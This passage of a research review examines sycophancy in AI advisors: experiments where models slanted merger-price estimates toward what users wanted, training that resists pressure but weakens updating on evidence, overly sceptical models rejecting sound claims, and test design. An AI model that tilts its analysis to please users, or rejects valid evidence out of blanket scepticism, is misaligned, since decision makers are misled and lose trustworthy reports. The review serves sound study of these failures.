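The benchmark can't show whether ACH itself helped, because models chose their own techniques and often combined several. Its version of ACH also favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the trial with British analysts, that rule would have left three tribes tied.

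Zhong and colleagues used another model to judge how well the hypotheses were grounded, argued and distinguished from one another. Experts who compared 1,500 pairs of answers ranked the models in much the same order, so the scores do not reflect only the judging model's preferences. But a well-argued hypothesis can be false, and the benchmark did not test whether the techniques made models less biased. A model may also slant its analysis towards the result a user wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that the models most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most susceptible to pressure to do so.

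### False balance

An advisor that gives every option equal space can create false balance, making weaker options look as well supported as stronger ones. Miller's proposal risks this because it calls for evidence for and against each option, "irrelevant of the judged likelihood of that option". Language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent paragraph in favor of almost any position.

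Suppose the manager's advisor lists four independent reasons to buy the competitor and four reasons not to. Each reason to buy is twice as likely to hold if the deal is good as if it is bad, while each reason against is only 1.2 times as likely to hold if the deal is bad as if it is good. Together, the eight reasons have a likelihood ratio of about 7.7 in favour of buying, so her confidence that the deal is good should rise from 70% to about 95%. If she assumes that the two sides cancel out, she will stay at 70%. The advisor will have left her much less sure than she should be, even though it did not flatter her or tell her anything false.

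The simplest remedy is to show how strong each item of evidence is, as Le and colleagues did with their charts. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose also ranking the hypotheses. Their system would give each item of evidence a starting weight and each link between items a strength, then combine these into a score for every hypothesis. Evidence could also count against other evidence. For example, if the large customers left only because the competitor had dropped a minor product, their departure would be a weaker sign of decline. A user who disagreed with a weight could change it and see how the ranking changed.

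Yin and colleagues have not tested this on people, and the ranking is only as good as the weights. In their medical illustration, every item starts with the same weight, and antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie for first. A ranking also brings back much of what Miller wanted to remove, because people may treat the top hypothesis as a recommendation and stop examining the others.

An advisor could reduce that risk by showing the manager the weighted evidence first, asking for her conclusion, and only then revealing its own total. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues with similar designs, including one that made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. These designs slightly reduced over-reliance, but they did not significantly improve performance, and people liked them least. That would be a serious drawback in software used for hundreds of routine decisions a day,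 but a manager considering one acquisition has time for the extra effort.

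## Can a model resist a user's pressure and still accept good evidence?

A model can resist pressure and still accept good evidence to some degree, but methods that make it resist users often make it less responsive to good evidence too. Training can reduce this side effect but does not reliably remove it. It is simpler to keep the user's opinion out of the model's input. This made models less agreeable in several experiments, and in one with a known right answer, neutral requests also led to better analysis.

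### Analysis that follows the user's wishes

A structured technique cannot protect the manager from a model that fills in the table to suit her. Allen and Peterson tested for this kind of slant in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, using invented data so that they knew the right answer. The data covered monthly prices in six departments at 50 hospitals over five years. Eighteen of the hospitals merged with others. Their prices then rose gradually by 7% to 10% in three departments and followed their previous trend in the other three. By the end, the mergers had raised prices by an average of 4.17%. A competent but simple analysis would find about 2%, because it would include the months before the increase had taken full effect.

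The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They asked the models either to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. Most models analysed the data 30 times for each request. The researchers then relabelled the data as shop revenue, repeated the experiment and got much the same results.

The most accurate models were often the most easily swayed. To measure how far a model moved when the user wanted to find no increase, Allen and Peterson calculated

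(average estimate for the neutral request − average estimate for the "no increase" request) ÷ average estimate for the neutral request.

A score of 0 means the user's wish had no effect, and a score of 1 means the estimated price increase disappeared. A model that estimated 4% for the neutral request and 1% for the other would score 0.75. The most accurate models scored closer to 1 than to 0. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all strongly reduced their estimates. When the user wanted to show an increase, the best models tended to exaggerate it.

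The user's wishes also affected the models' methods. Models were generally most likely to account for lasting differences between hospitals, as a good analyst would, when the request was neutral. Few models noticed that the price increases built up gradually. Noticing this makes the estimate larger, and the models that did were mostly advanced ones whose user wanted to show an increase. These models were more likely to take a correct step when it helped the user's case, so a reader checking their work might have found no error.

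Allen and Peterson suggest that capable models are easier to sway because they know more ways to analyse the data, and so can pick one that gives the answer the user wants. If so, some weaker models may have looked steady because they made the same crude mistake every time, which earns a perfect score for stability.

It is also debatable whether a model is wrong to help a user who says "I want to show". The user may want the best case for one side, as a lawyer's client does. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimates. That is the right standard for the manager's advisor, because the manager will use the estimates to decide how much to pay.

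The 14 models are now out of date, and some newer ones do well under a different kind of pressure. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. A student submitted a correct solution but insisted that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%, compared with 46.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A model's accuracy without pressure was only loosely related to how well it resisted.

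Capable models can therefore resist pressure on problems they can check. In an open-ended analysis of a company, they could more easily shift toward the user's view. A model could also score 100% on this part of the test by confirming every solution, so a high score does not show that it would accept a student's valid objection.

### Training a model to stand firm

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured a model's resistance to pressure separately from its willingness to learn. They asked a model a question, responded to its answer, and recorded whether the answer changed. They defined two rates:

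yielding rate = right answers abandoned under unsupported pressure ÷ all answers that were right at first

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after good evidence ÷ all answers that were wrong at first

The researchers applied pressure by having the user suggest a wrong answer and ask, "Are you sure?" They supplied evidence by giving the model a reference note that supported the right answer. For example, one model attributed a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then correctly changed its answer to Max Bruch after seeing a note about Bruch's concerto. A good advisor rarely gives in to the pressure (a low yielding rate) and often corrects its answer when given the evidence (a high updating rate).

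The researchers tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics. Average yielding rates ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B, and average updating rates ranged from 54% to 64%. They then trained each model on pairs of answers to prefer those that did not yield to pressure.

The largest drop in updating occurred when Llama-3.1-8B checked facts. Training reduced its yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented the same information as a personal belief. On similar questions before training, the model had yielded 91% of the time and updated from reference notes 80% of the time. After training, it therefore still yielded more than half the time and corrected only about a quarter of its mistakes when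 shown good evidence.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users have evidence. If every challenge is either unsupported pressure against a right answer or good evidence against a wrong one, the training raises accuracy by 32.9 points in the first case and lowers it by 53.7 points in the second. It therefore makes the model's final answers more accurate overall only if at least 62% of challenges are unsupported pressure. A manager who usually provides documents as evidence would be better off with the untrained model.

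The drop in updating was not always so large. When Llama-3.1 answered questions about obscure facts, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased updating by about 10. In each of the three models that learned to resist pressure, at least one measure of updating fell on three of the four question sets, though some drops were only a point or two. The training failed on Qwen3, which yielded more often afterwards on all four sets.

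Training a model to resist pressure and accept good evidence at the same time worked better. In fact-checking, this combined training made Llama-3.1 yield to pressure 26.4 percentage points less often, which was most of the extra resistance, and update on good evidence slightly more often. But the training failed to improve both abilities in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set, so developers need to check how often each model they train yields and updates.

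To look for an explanation inside the models, Ma and colleagues ranked each model's neurons, its basic computing units, by how much they contributed to yielding to pressure and to updating on evidence. On the questions about misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both behaviours. The researchers tried to separate the two by adjusting the models' internal activity, but this brought only modest improvements, in a minority of the settings they tried.

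### Deference to users and to other sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, offers a broader explanation of why the two behaviours are linked. Models revise their answers in response to claims from any source in their prompts, including the user. On this view, a model is sycophantic about facts when it gives the user's claims too much weight, whether or not it has a tendency to please people.

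Four recent models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described the source as having a better record. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

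In another test, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. A model that agreed just to win the user's approval should then have agreed less, but the user's false belief had about as much influence as before. This supports the view that models treat the belief as information.

In the next experiment, the model's first answer was wrong on half the questions, and the claim gave the right answer, so following it would help. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted answers from sources described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

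Opus 5 hardly distinguished between an unsupported opinion and a reliable source, with a gap of six points compared with Sonnet 5's 20, yet it would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. An ideal advisor would have a far larger gap than either. Sonnet 5's 98% is not entirely good, because the supposedly reliable source was wrong in half the cases. Opus 5 may also have had good reason to be more confident in its own answers.

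To rule out differences in confidence between models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested the same model with and without an instruction to avoid sycophancy towards the user, without mentioning other sources. The instruction made the model less sycophantic but also less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely related (a correlation of 0.87 for the four recent models).

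In two small open models, the researchers then deleted the 1,000 numerical weights that contributed most to sycophancy, out of the billions that determine how each model behaves. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but accepted fewer corrections from credible sources.

Trusting users' claims too much does not explain every kind of sycophancy. Users in the hospital experiment made no claim about what the data contained, yet their wishes still shifted the estimates. Deleting the weights also had no consistent effect on flattery or on excessive approval of users' conduct. A model that weighs claims perfectly could therefore still slant its analysis towards what a manager hopes to find.

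### Rejecting users who are right

An earlier experiment shows how training against sycophancy can over-correct. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 cases in which models had answered a question wrongly. They added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure, and counted how often the model accepted that answer.

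Researchers compared several ways of reducing sycophancy, including training a model on examples that disagreed with false claims and using their own method, SMART. SMART explores different lines of reasoning and rewards each step that brings the model closer to the right answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the difference between these two methods.

| Method | Accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | Right suggestions accepted |
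|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training it to disagree with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Without a suggestion from the user, the model was right 56.7% of the time. SMART recovered most of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and the model still responded to correct ones. The two other models showed a similar pattern. All three were small and are now old, but the result shows that a model can resist users more without rejecting their correct suggestions.

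SMART probably did well on both measures because it taught models to work through the question again instead of trusting or distrusting the user. That can help only if the model can find the answer by reconsidering, so it could do little for a question that depends on facts the model lacks, such as why the competitor's customers left.

These tests also use different standards for what a model should accept. Beigi and colleagues count accepting a true suggestion without evidence as a success, although the same willingness would lead the model to accept a false one. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) instead gives models documents that deliberately contradict the facts, and counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer. For an advisor, the better standard is how well the available evidence supports a claim, since neither the model nor the manager knows the truth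 in advance.

A model can also be too sceptical before anyone puts pressure on it. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models whether claims about cause and effect were sound. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the unsound claims but also 60% of the sound ones. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes. Each model judged only 50 sound claims, so the figures are approximate, but the gap between these two models is too large to be due to chance. An advisor like Haiku would reject most of the manager's good arguments.

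Chang then told models that their answers on a harder set of cases were probably wrong and that they should think again, whether or not the answers were right.

| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
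| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.2 was about five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but its accuracy still fell because it had far fewer wrong answers to change. Out of 100 cases, it started with 88 right answers and lost 11 of them, while correcting eight of its 12 wrong answers. For a general request to reconsider to help, a more accurate model must be more selective about which answers it changes. The manager would do better to ask a good model about a particular fact than to ask whether it is sure.

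Claude 3.5 Haiku was too sceptical of sound claims but also quick to give up its right answers. Making a model more sceptical in general therefore does not guarantee that it will resist pressure.

Chang proposes using a second model to check the first. The second model does not have the right answer, but it rejects a reply that contradicts the first model's reasoning or rests only on the user's opinion. This could catch a reply that recommends a deal after the model's reasoning concluded that the deal was bad. Chang found that the check improved results on another set of problems, but did not test which part of the procedure was responsible. The check would also pass an analysis that was consistent but wrong, like a hospital study that used a poor method throughout.

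### Keeping the user's opinion out of the prompt

A model cannot lean towards the answer a manager wants if its input does not show which answer that is. The manager can ask a neutral question, start a new conversation or turn off the features that give the model information about her. A developer can also remove her opinion from the input before the model begins its assessment.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared how models reply to neutral questions and to statements. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a first language have stronger bonds, and turned each into matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy, which included flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than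 replies to questions. Scores were higher still when users said they believed the statement, and highest when they said they were convinced of it.

The size of this difference is hard to interpret because a question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The second experiment is more useful because it started with statements and compared ways of handling them. The figures below are estimates from a statistical analysis, so only the differences between them matter.

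| How the system handled the user's statement | Sycophancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Answered it directly | 1.13 |
| Told the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Had the model rewrite it as a question, then answer | 0.16 |
| Had a separate model rewrite it and pass on only the question | −0.55 |

The last method reduced sycophancy almost three times as much as the instruction did. Rewriting the statement in the same conversation helped less, probably because the model could still read the original. In another test, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had only a small effect, which makes sense because the opinion stayed in the prompt.

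Personal context can reveal what a user wants even when the question is neutral. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model replied without context, with a student's full chat history, or with a profile of the student drawn from that history. The researchers measured how often a model gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

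| Model | No hint of fault, without context | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a short profile did far more harm than the long history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average increase in their profile experiment, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user,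 by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and nine for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Starting a new conversation can therefore help even if the old one contained nothing personal.

But a model can still side with the user in a new conversation. Even without any context, the five models found no fault with the user in 30% to 73% of these cases. The users described the conflicts themselves and then asked whether they had been wrong, so the prompts still showed which side was the user's.

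A developer can go further by hiding which side the user is on. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 disputes, including one between roommates over whether to wash dishes right after dinner or soak them overnight. A model that judged only the arguments would give the same verdict whether the prompt called a position "my" opinion or "their" opinion. The researchers let two models consult copies of themselves whose prompts didn't say which opinion was the user's. The models mostly accepted the copy's verdict, so their decisions came close to those of a model that was never given this information.

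This worked even though the model giving the final answer had access to the user's position. In the grader experiment, by contrast, the models were given the user's belief and told only that the user would not see their reply, which made little difference. Telling a model that the user won't see its reply is therefore no substitute for hiding the user's opinion from it.

The hospital experiment is the best evidence that leaving a user's wishes out of a request can improve the result as well as reduce agreement with the user. All three requests used the same data, and the models' analyses were generally best when the user asked only to determine the effect. The other experiments in this group used debatable questions or personal disputes, so they cannot show how often hiding the user's opinion would have improved the model's answer.

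### When the user's opinion contains information

Hiding the user's opinion from a model removes useful information if the opinion is well informed. According to *PARROT* (2025), the SycEval study found that models changed their answers to suit the user in about 58% of cases in mathematics and medicine, and that most of these changes corrected a wrong answer. The proportion of corrections depends on how often the users in the test were right, but the result shows that a model that never receives objections will miss some good ones.

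The manager loses little if she makes the final decision herself, because she can combine the model's assessment with her own beliefs. The loss is greater when someone else relies on the model's verdict alone. Suppose her board follows a model that is right on about 75% of deals and has never heard her opinion. She knows the industry well in half of the deals, and is right on about 90% of those. If the board followed her on those deals and the model on the rest, it would be right 82.5% of the time. The board can get this benefit without showing her opinion to the model, by asking for both assessments separately and considering her record.

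The loss is more serious when a system removes facts along with the opinion. The manager might write, "I'm convinced we should buy this company, because the customers who left only wanted a product it no longer sells." If a model reduces this to "Should we buy this company?", it removes both her conviction and her explanation for the lost customers. A better version would keep the explanation, attribute it to the company or the manager, and ask how much it should affect the price. None of these experiments measured how often rewriting removes useful facts.

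How the manager presents her evidence also affects how the model responds. Ma and colleagues found that models corrected fewer mistakes when the user offered a reference note as a personal belief, with an average drop of 7 to 15 points depending on the model. If the manager has a list of the competitor's current contracts, she should attach it instead of writing that she thinks most customers have stayed.

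Models can also trust official-looking information too much. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, most models gave nearly as much weight to a user who reported the result of a lookup tool as to the tool itself. A manager who writes that "the accounts confirm" steady sales may therefore get the answer she wants even if she has misread the accounts. The model should see the accounts if possible, and otherwise treat her summary as less certain.

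A system that hides the decision maker's opinion has to keep hiding it throughout the conversation. If she replies that the assessment is wrong because two of the lost customers have returned, her message contains both pressure and evidence. One model could extract the claim about the customers and send it, with any supporting document, to a new copy that has not seen her objection. The developer could then use a model that responds readily to evidence, as Sonnet 5 does, with less risk that it will give in to pressure.

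The system still has to request the sales records and customer lists any buyer would want, because hiding her opinion does not supply facts she never mentions.

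## How should an AI advisor be tested?

The best test of an AI advisor is whether people make better decisions with it than without it. The test must count the people the advisor misleads as well as those it corrects. Testing only the model's replies is cheaper and can rule out bad advisors early, but slightly rewording the prompts or switching graders can change the results. Users' ratings are a worse guide, because people can like an advisor that agrees with their mistakes.

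### Counting users who start out right

An experiment that recruits only people who are wrong can't show how often an advisor misleads people who are right. Suppose 1,000 managers each judge a deal before consulting an advisor, and 600 of them are right at first. Advisor A corrects 40% of the managers who are wrong but misleads 15% of those who are right. Advisor B corrects 30% and misleads 3%. An experiment on only the managers who were wrong would favor A, although 702 of the 1,000 would be right after consulting B, compared with 670 after consulting A.

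| Managers | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 510 | 582 |
| Wrong before, right after | 160 | 120 |
| Right before, wrong after | 90 | 18 |
| Wrong before and after | 240 | 280 |
| Share right at the end | 67% | 70.2% |

Researchers who tested only the 400 managers who started out wrong would prefer A, but B is better for all 1,000. If 800 of the 1,000 had started out right, A would have lowered the share who were right from 80% to 76%, while B would have raised it to 83.6%.

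Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, derives a rule for language models that reconsider their answers, and the same arithmetic applies to people who take advice. If a is the share who start out right, c is the share of wrong answers that change to right, and k is the share of right answers that change to wrong, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k.

This is positive only when a is below c ÷ (c + k). Advisor A therefore helps a group only if fewer than 72.7% of its members start out right, and advisor B only if fewer than 90.9% do. A is better than B only when fewer than about 45% start out right. Researchers should report c and k separately so a company can estimate the effect on its own managers. The estimate would be rough, since experienced managers may be harder both to correct and to mislead.

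People also change their minds without advice. Suppose another 1,000 managers, 600 of whom are right at first, reconsider their answers without advice. If 40 switch from wrong to right and 30 switch from right to wrong, 61% end up right. Advisor B's contribution is then 9.2 percentage points rather than 10.2.

Researchers often measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes it as telling good AI advice from bad and acting on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a version in which researchers record whether a person's first answer was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person switched. They can't classify anyone whose first answer matched the advice, because they can't tell whether that person relied on it.

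This gap is serious in a test for sycophancy, because an advisor that agreed with everyone would leave the researchers with nobody to classify. The four-way count includes the people the advisor agreed with, and it also works for an advisor that sets out evidence without giving a verdict. But it misses changes in confidence. A manager who goes from 70% to 95% sure that a bad deal is good stays in the same row of the table, so researchers need to record probabilities as well as decisions.

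### What earlier experiments left out

A test of an AI advisor should include a group that gets no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann could find that an agreeable chatbot moderated people's choices only because some of their participants had no chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had no such group. In one of their studies, 198 people drafted emails, got feedback from one of four versions of a chatbot, and revised their drafts. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The improvement may have come from the feedback or just from writing a second draft. The group without advice should also get the same documents and spend as long on the decision as everyone else, so that extra time to think cannot explain the result.

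Researchers should measure bias separately from accuracy. To measure bias, they can give half the participants the documents that favour a deal first and the other half the documents that count against it, then let everyone read everything. If the two halves still rate the deal differently, what they read first is influencing them. An advisor that closes this gap has reduced the bias but may have led both halves to the same wrong answer, so researchers also need cases with known answers. The trial of ACH with British analysts used a case with a known answer but did not lead the analysts to favour any answer beforehand.

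If an advisor combines several features, researchers need to test each one alone. The AI facilitator in the hiring task combined three features, and Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed with people and how warmly it spoke to them. To test two features, such as hiding the user's opinion and listing the evidence for both sides, researchers need four versions of the advisor: one with neither feature, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

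Tests should include people who have experience with the decision and people who often use chatbots. Results from beginners might not apply to either group, because experts may already do what an advisor recommends and frequent users may have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement.

Researchers also have to check that people and models did what the design required. Only five of the 25 analysts who learned ACH followed its counting rule, and a career agent instructed to challenge people almost never did. Researchers should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because people who follow instructions may be more careful decision makers anyway.

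### Measuring sycophancy without known answers

Testers rarely know whether a real acquisition was a good idea. *BASIL* avoids this problem by comparing a model's answers with one another. Researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is, given some evidence. They ask again after adding that another person believes the outcome will happen, and a third time after adding that the user believes it. The shift between the first and second answers could be a reasonable response to someone's opinion. The method treats any further shift between the second and third answers as sycophancy, because it occurs only because the opinion is the user's.

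The researchers measured these shifts in log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), on three tasks, including forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral. When the user stated a belief, GPT-4o mini's estimate shifted towards it by 0.398 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 60%. But the estimate shifted by 0.323 when the belief was someone else's, so only a small part of the shift was specific to the user. The estimate from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, shifted by 1.16 towards the user's belief, enough to raise 50% to about 76%, and hardly shifted when the belief was someone else's. A test that compared only the first and third answers would have counted all of GPT-4o mini's shift as sycophancy.

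The method may underestimate sycophancy, because mentioning only one person's opinion can hint at what the user thinks. The part of the shift that the method does not count as sycophancy also matters if the manager will combine the verdict with her own prior, because she would then count her opinion twice.

*BASIL* also tests whether a model's answers follow from its own beliefs. Suppose that, before hearing about any lost customers, a model thinks there is a 40% chance that the competitor's business is declining. It thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing such losses in a declining business and a 6% chance in a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, learning of the losses should raise its estimate to

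(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.06 × 0.6) = 87%.

Suppose a model estimates a 75% chance that a business is declining, but its other beliefs imply a higher figure. It has underreacted to the evidence. If the manager then says she is convinced the business is declining and the model raises its estimate to 85%, the estimate becomes more consistent with its other beliefs, but only because it moved towards her view. The researchers found that, in most models, sycophancy generally made answers less consistent when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and more consistent when it had underreacted. Testers therefore need to measure both how far an answer shifts towards the user's view and how far it is from what the model's other beliefs imply.

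Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A model that overestimates how often healthy companies lose several large customers at once could pass this test and still give the manager bad advice. The way testers ask for a probability also affects the measured error. When the researchers asked models how many times out of ten they would predict an outcome, instead of asking for a percentage, the average error before anyone gave an opinion rose from 0.31 to 0.43.

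### Matched flawed and corrected texts

Pairing each flawed document with a corrected copy lets a tester detect both false reassurance and needless alarm. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) prepared 20 descriptions of clinical research methods. Ten contained one major flaw each, and the other ten were the same texts with the flaw corrected. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review each text, varied how expert, confident or authoritative the user seemed, and collected 4,200 responses.

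The models judged a flawed text to be sound in only three of 2,100 responses, all from OpenAI's models. But they often recommended major revision of the corrected texts, Anthropic's models in 14.5% of responses and OpenAI's in 48.8%. Both rates were substantially higher in a smaller test that used the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude products instead of the developer interface.

If the test had included only flawed texts, both companies' models would have had nearly perfect scores, and so would a model that recommended major revision of every text. Even if OpenAI's models had recommended major revision for every flawed text, they would have been only about twice as likely to recommend it for a flawed text as for a sound one. If they recommended it to a researcher who thought there was a 50% chance that her methods had a major flaw, she should therefore raise her estimate to 67% at most. For Anthropic's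 models, the maximum is 87%.

The models recommended needless revision somewhat more often when the user sounded confident or claimed authority, the opposite of what sycophancy would produce. This could be chance, because how the request was presented had no significant effect overall (p = 0.26). Furtmann and Gerard may have missed flaws in some corrected texts, but the gap between the companies remained when they excluded the texts that models flagged most often. The test used ten pairs from one field, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

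Testers could apply the same design to the manager's problem by preparing two files, one in which the competitor's large customers have left and one in which they have renewed their contracts. They could submit each file twice, once with a statement of her enthusiasm for the deal and once without. A good advisor's assessment should change with the facts about the customers but not with what she hopes to hear.

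### Problems with existing benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can disagree because they measure different behaviour. SycEval and ELEPHANT, for example, gave Gemini opposite rankings. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can learn to defend its factual answers while still telling people that they behaved well. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 studied open agreement with checkable claims. Only 16 studied subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as choosing which evidence to mention, though these are the greater danger for a manager asking about a deal.

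Some benchmarks also count good behaviour as sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that SycEval counts any change of answer as sycophancy, even from wrong to right, and that ELEPHANT can penalise a model for acknowledging someone's feelings. In their own benchmark, a simulated user presses a model over five messages. The model gets one score for sycophancy and another for whether it ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

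The sycophancy rates of eight current models ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) in the relevant scenarios. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's rate to 7.4%, but its failure rate on the second score rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The sycophancy rate alone would have shown a clear improvement. Of the sycophantic failures that the grader cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed nearly all of them.

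*FIGS* is less useful for detecting over-correction. One of its rules requires a model to change its position when the user provides good evidence, and none of the eight models broke it. The scenarios may be too easy, since small models in earlier experiments often ignored good evidence. The choice of scenarios could also distort the comparison between models. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

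Small differences in a test's wording can produce a misleading result. SycEval reported that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that SycEval's mildest early objections suggest a particular answer, while the matching late ones only ask whether the model is sure. They wrote late objections that also suggested an answer. Naming an answer made models 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to give it. When both early and late objections named an answer, models gave way more often to the late ones in three of five comparisons.

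Moving an instruction about the reply's format from the objection to the original question also changed the results. One model abandoned right answers 19 points more often, and another did so about eight points less often. Gupta and colleagues tested only small open models, so they cannot say how much these problems affected SycEval's results for commercial ones.

Limiting the length of replies can also hide a model's ability to correct itself. Lee had a user tell small models that their answer seemed wrong and ask if they were sure. With replies of up to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The longer replies would have scored worse on a benchmark that counted only abandoned answers.

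Lee also adjusted the model's internal activity without letting it reason. One adjustment stopped it from abandoning any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only how often it abandoned right answers, even though it had almost stopped correcting wrong ones.

Most of these tests use another model to grade free-form replies, and results can vary widely between graders. In one experiment in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek labelled 6.67% of responses sycophantic, while GPT-4o mini labelled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. The difference seemed to come from replies that neither endorsed nor rejected a false claim. In *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users, two graders ranked models similarly, but on one measure the first scored every model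 6 to 34 points higher than the second did. A single grader's rankings may therefore be more reliable than its percentages, but testers should have people grade a sample of the replies before trusting either.

### Why users' approval is a poor measure

Companies can easily collect ratings from users, but OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to its sycophantic update of GPT-4o. Naveed and Fain compared users' approval with accuracy. They used four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one told to put accuracy first, one given no special instructions, and two told to agree with the user, one more strongly than the other. They challenged each version repeatedly on questions with known answers. Separately, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

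After the challenges, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, the mildly agreeable one 44.7% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. But people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of five, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Ratings for the ordinary and strongly agreeable versions did not differ significantly. A company that relied on these ratings would have rejected the accuracy-first version and could not have told that the strongly agreeable version was less reliable than the ordinary one.

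The policy questions had no agreed right answer, and people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement, so this result does not show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with that version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, which could be good or bad depending on how much confidence was justified. People's ratings of an advisor don't show whether its advice is good, but a developer still needs to know whether people like it, because they may stop using one they dislike.

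Users could judge an AI more favorably for agreeing with them even if they cared only about accuracy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company whose AI is less reliable on a user's topic than its advertising suggests. The company wants to hide this from the user, who judges the AI by its answers and sometimes checks one against the truth.

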